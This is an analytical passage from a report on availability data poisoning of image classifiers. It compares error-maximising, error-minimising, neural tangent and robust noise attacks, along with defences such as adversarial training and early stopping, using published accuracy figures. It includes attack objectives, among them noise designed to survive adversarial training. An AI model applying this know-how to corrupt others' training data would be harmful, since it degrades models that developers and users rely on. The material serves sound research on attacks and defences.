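A high loss under a frozen model is a poor predictor of the loss of a victim who trains on the same images. A small example, constructed for this report, shows how much the two losses can differ. Each input has two features and a label *y* of +1 or −1. The first feature represents the visible content and equals *y* for 90% of inputs and −*y* for the rest. The second is faint but always correct, with the value 0.1*y*. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.2.

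A model trained on clean data can score each input by multiplying its second feature by 10, which gives a hinge loss of 0. The attacker changes the second feature to −0.1*y* in every training input. The victim fits the altered data by multiplying by −10 instead.

| Model | Hinge loss on altered inputs | Hinge loss on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained earlier on clean data | 2 | 0 |
| Trained on the altered data | 0 | 2 |

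The victim gets every clean input wrong. If it had trained on the earlier model's answers instead, it would have learned the original sign and got every clean input right. The content feature was also available and would have given an error of only 10%, but the faint feature fitted the altered data better.

Huang and colleagues had tried error-maximising noise and found that it barely hurt the network when each image had its own pattern. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) point to the length of the search as an explanation, since Huang and colleagues adjusted the noise in 20 steps and Fowl and colleagues used 250. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, the victim's accuracy was 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. A different method that takes a single step left it at 76.35%.

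The number of steps may not be the whole explanation. Fowl and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of untargeted noise, which is aimed at no particular class, depends on its random starting point, and that they report one of their better sets. On ImageNet, untargeted noise reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while noise aimed at a chosen wrong class reduced it to 1.45%. They suspect that the untargeted search pushed most images towards a few classes, so the added features did little to distinguish the labels and the victim model did not use them.

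### Speed of learning and early stopping

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs each. They recorded the final test accuracy and the peak test accuracy across all epochs. A victim who checks accuracy on clean held-out images can stop training near the peak, so a poison that leads to low final accuracy may do much less harm in practice.

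The table gives some of their results. The second column is the share of altered images that fooled a separate ResNet-18 trained on clean data, where they measured it.

| Noise | Fooled a clean-trained network | Final test accuracy | Peak test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, 10 steps | 14.24% | 61.84% | 83.43% |
| Error-maximising, 100 steps | 83.90% | 11.59% | 45.02% |
| Error-maximising, 250 steps | 95.55% | 8.15% | 57.30% |
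| Error-maximising, with colour shifts and warping | 100.00% | 80.00% | 80.31% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per image | – | 32.83% | 33.77% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | – | 19.19% | 33.22% |
| Random, 4 coloured blocks per class | – | 11.45% | 24.51% |
| Random, 1,024 coloured blocks per class | 8.35% | 11.64% | 66.58% |

The 250-step noise produced the lowest final accuracy, but the victim could have reached 57.30% by stopping at epoch 8, probably because the network learns some of the true content before it comes to depend on the noise. Final accuracy was higher under the error-minimising noise with a separate pattern for each image, but early stopping raised it by less than a percentage point.

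How often a poison fools a model trained on clean data poorly predicts both peak and final test accuracy when a network is trained on that poison. The noise with colour shifts and warping fooled the clean-trained model every time, yet training on it gave the highest final accuracy in the table and the second-highest peak. Random blocks fooled the clean-trained model only 8.35% of the time, yet training on them brought final accuracy down to 11.64%. Only a network trained on a random pattern can learn to use it as a perfect clue to the label.

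How quickly the victim learned the poison was a better guide. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues noted the first epoch at which training loss fell below 0.5, and found that poisons that reached this point sooner tended to produce lower peak test accuracy. They suggest that anyone designing such noise should try to make training loss low early on, which is the opposite of what an attacker would do if they used high training loss as a proxy for poor generalisation.

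The evidence for this correlation is limited to one dataset, one architecture and one training schedule, and 14 of the 25 poisons are random patterns of two related types. Even these patterns don't all follow the correlation. Those with more blocks were generally learned faster, but the lowest peaks came with 4 and 16 blocks. The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, and nearly 85% of the poisons had reached it by epoch 10, so most of the comparison rests on differences of a few epochs. Fast learning also doesn't indicate harm by itself, since a network can learn an easy clean dataset quickly too.

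### The strongest case for maximising training loss

The best result for the proxy comes from Lu and colleagues, whose training-loss attack had done almost nothing under injection. For whole-set perturbation they call the same simplification feasible, and say it "might be the only viable approach". The victim trains only on altered images, so the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{D_p}\;\min_{w}\; L(D_p, w).$$

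An attacker who injects points can raise this kind of objective by adding a few that the victim leaves unfitted while it fits the clean data well. Lu and colleagues argue that this cannot happen when no clean points remain. Their attack reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 16.65%. Training took 1.8 hours, compared with 162 hours for their held-out attack under injection.

The 16.65% is slightly better for the attacker than the 19.93% Lu and colleagues list for error-minimising noise, but the comparison is uneven. Their figures for error-minimising noise match those of Huang and colleagues to two decimal places at every level of perturbation, so they probably come from the earlier paper. Lu and colleagues also say that their own noise has no explicit size limit. A large enough change could wipe out the content of the images.

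It is also unclear what the attack was maximising by the end. If a ResNet-18 can fit any set of altered images, the minimised loss is about zero whichever alterations the attacker chooses, so the attacker has no meaningful way to raise it. The explanations that follow are this report's own.

The attacker may have benefited from never training its copy of the victim to an exact fit while searching for the poison. In the injection experiments, this copy started out trained on clean data and took 20 training steps between changes to the poison. If the whole-set attack worked the same way, its first changes raised the loss of a clean-trained model, much as error-maximising noise does, and its later changes raised the loss of a copy that had partly adapted. This could have added features of wrong classes to the noise, and those features would harm test accuracy however well the final victim fitted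 them.

Alternatively, the unlimited noise may have destroyed so much of the training images' content that the victim could only memorise them. Test accuracy would then be close to chance whether the final training loss was high or low. Lu and colleagues don't report the victim's accuracy on the altered training images or a relabelling test like Fowl and colleagues', either of which would help to separate these cases.

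Held-out loss also works as an objective here, despite the remark that only one approach is viable. Liao and colleagues' held-out attack on all of CIFAR-10 did substantial damage, although less than error-minimising noise. Maximising a training loss can produce a very damaging poison when the attacker controls everything, but minimising one does nearly as much damage, so it is hard to attribute the attack's success to high training loss.

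### Mixing in clean data

Leaving a small portion of the training data clean removes most of the harm. Huang and colleagues compared networks trained on a partly altered dataset with networks trained on only the clean part of it. The table also gives the corresponding figures for Lu and colleagues' attack.

| Share of images altered | Clean part alone | With error-minimising noise | With Lu and colleagues' noise |
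|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% | 93.22% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | 92.80% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | 91.85% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 85.77% |
| 100% | – | 19.93% | 16.65% |

With 80% of the images altered, the victim's model was slightly more accurate than if it had been trained on only the clean images. This is still a partial success for a data owner, because the 40,000 altered images added only 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but it is a failure for an attacker who wants to harm the model. Fowl and colleagues found much the same with error-maximising noise. Even when only a tenth of the images were clean, accuracy was 85.34%, compared with 82.30% when training on that tenth alone.

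The two-feature example also has a sudden change of this sort. If 80% of the inputs are altered, the faint feature has the wrong sign in 80% of cases, so a victim who relies on it can get at most 80% of the training data right, by reversing it. The content feature gets 90% right, so the best rule is to follow the content, and the error on clean data is 10%. Once the altered share passes 90%, the reversed faint feature becomes the better predictor, and error on clean data jumps to 100%. Training error is 10% when 80% of the inputs are altered and the poison is harmless, and it falls to zero when every input is altered.

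Real networks may avoid the poison's effect in another way, by using the noise where it is present and the content elsewhere. In either case, learning the content helps the network fit the clean images.

A shortcut can also be confined to one class. When Huang and colleagues altered only the bird images in CIFAR-10, the network misclassified clean images of birds but learned the other nine classes almost normally. In a face-recognition dataset of 10,575 people, they altered the photographs of 50. The trained model recognised those 50 people in 16% of clean photographs and everyone else in 86%. Although the 50 people's photographs are a tiny share of the data, the network can't learn their faces from anyone else's photographs.

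### Neural tangent attacks

Neural tangent generalisation attacks, which Yuan and Wu introduced in 2021, keep the held-out objective but evaluate it with less computation. The behaviour of an extremely wide network during training follows a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel. Using this kernel, an attacker can calculate the average predictions such a network would make after training, without training it.

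For squared loss, the standard formula for these predictions on held-out inputs *V* after training time *t* is

$$\bar f_t(V) = K_{VD}\,K_{DD}^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta K_{DD}\,t}\right)Y,$$

where *K*<sub>DD</sub> holds the similarities among the altered training inputs, *K*<sub>VD</sub> holds their similarities to the held-out inputs, *Y* holds the labels and η is the learning rate. As *t* grows, the exponential term vanishes and the network fits the training labels exactly. Training loss is then zero for any noise that leaves *K*<sub>DD</sub> invertible. But the held-out predictions still depend on the noise through both kernels, so the attacker still has a slope to follow.

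This approach does not assume a particular victim architecture, but it is no longer among the strongest. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on altered versions of CIFAR-10 and measured its test accuracy.

| Noise | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 30.76% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 32.21% |
| DeepConfuse | 40.21% |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 47.30% |
| Robust error-minimising | 52.88% |
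| Neural tangent | 55.32% |
| Autoregressive | 57.95% |
| Error-maximising | 76.56% |

DeepConfuse trains a separate network to produce noise that raises the victim's loss on clean data. The one-pixel shortcut changes the same pixel in every image of a class.

Error-maximising noise comes last here, although it cut accuracy to 6.25% in the original experiments. Starting from a pretrained network may explain part of the difference, because such a network already has useful features and needs fewer training steps. The order also varies between papers that trained from scratch. Error-maximising noise beat neural tangent noise in Yu and colleagues' comparison but lost to it in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022). A ranking from a single setting is therefore weak evidence that one objective is better than another.

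### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, in which the victim keeps altering the training images to raise the model's loss, is the most reliable defence against these poisons. A model trained this way cannot rely on a faint pattern that the changes can erase. If the victim allows large enough changes, they can also turn a poisoned image back into the clean original.

Fu and colleagues tested this with noise of up to 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10.

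| Largest change by the victim | Clean data | Error-minimising | Error-maximising | Neural tangent | Robust error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 16.27% | 27.09% |
| 1 level | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 41.53% | 28.21% |
| 2 levels | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 85.13% | 30.69% |
| 4 levels | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 88.96% | 48.16% |

Adversarial training with changes half as large as the noise restored nearly all the accuracy that such training allows. The training losses are consistent with the noise acting as a shortcut. As the victim's changes grew, its loss on images with error-minimising noise rose until it matched its loss on clean images. The noise was no longer making the task easier, and test accuracy recovered.

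The last column is Fu and colleagues' answer to the defence. They choose noise that keeps the loss low even after the victim has made its worst changes:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \rho_u}\;\max_{\|\delta'_i\| \le \rho_a}\;\ell(\theta;\, x_i+\delta_i+\delta'_i,\, y_i).$$

The noise limit ρ<sub>u</sub> must be larger than the victim's limit ρ<sub>a</sub>. Otherwise, the victim can cancel the noise exactly, so its worst-case loss is at least as high as its loss on the clean image. With this noise, both the training loss and the test accuracy stayed low.

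Hapuarachchi and Xiong obtained similar results in 2026 with a different network, VGG19, and changes of up to 4 levels. Accuracy was typically about 85% with clean data, 83.41% with neural tangent noise and 85.11% with error-maximising noise, but it fell to 51.09% with robust error-minimising noise and 12.20% with the one-pixel shortcut. The one-pixel result makes sense if the attacker changes that pixel by much more than 4 levels, because the victim's changes are then too small to hide it.

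The defence takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Measures that need less computation sometimes work. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report in their review that converting images to greyscale or compressing them weakens many kinds of noise, and that one method that finds and removes linearly separable patterns raised accuracy on neural tangent poison from 40.78% to 82.21%. They also cite evidence that error-minimising and error-maximising noise do not protect data against contrastive learning, which learns from images without labels. One would expect this if the noise works mainly by predicting the label.

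### The gap between training and validation accuracy

A victim may notice the poison because training accuracy is very high and validation accuracy is very low, but would not notice it from training loss alone. In Fowl and colleagues' main experiment, the two accuracies differed by about 94 percentage points, compared with about 5 for an ordinary ResNet-18 that fits its training set.

The check works only if the validation images are clean. If a victim holds out part of a scraped dataset in which every image carries the noise, the same shortcut may work on both parts, and validation accuracy could look excellent. Early stopping needs clean validation data for the same reason. A moderate gap is also hard to interpret, because models trained on clean data can have one, as the small Inception network described earlier did.

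Some poisons are designed to avoid the gap. *Deferred Poisoning*, a 2026 AAAI paper by He, Tian and colleagues, describes an attack that aims to keep the victim model's accuracy on clean images normal while making the model fragile. The added noise keeps the loss low on both clean and altered images but increases its curvature, or how sharply the loss bends as the input changes. Where the slope is zero, an input change of size *h* raises the loss by about half the curvature times *h*². With *h* = 0.1, a curvature of 2 adds 0.01 to the loss and a curvature of 200 adds 1.

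On TinyImageNet, the poisoned models' validation accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean models' for all three architectures. The poisoning was less well hidden on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 5 to 14 points, and on SVHN, where it fell by 4 to 7. He and colleagues nevertheless describe the clean and poisoned accuracies as almost the same.

The hidden damage appeared when the inputs were slightly degraded compared with the validation images. On CIFAR-10, adding Gaussian noise to the test images reduced a clean VGG16 network's accuracy from 89% to 80%, and a poisoned network's from 75% to 45%. This is not strictly an availability attack, because it doesn't mainly target accuracy on ordinary clean data. Like training loss, held-out loss on clean images would not reflect most of the harm.
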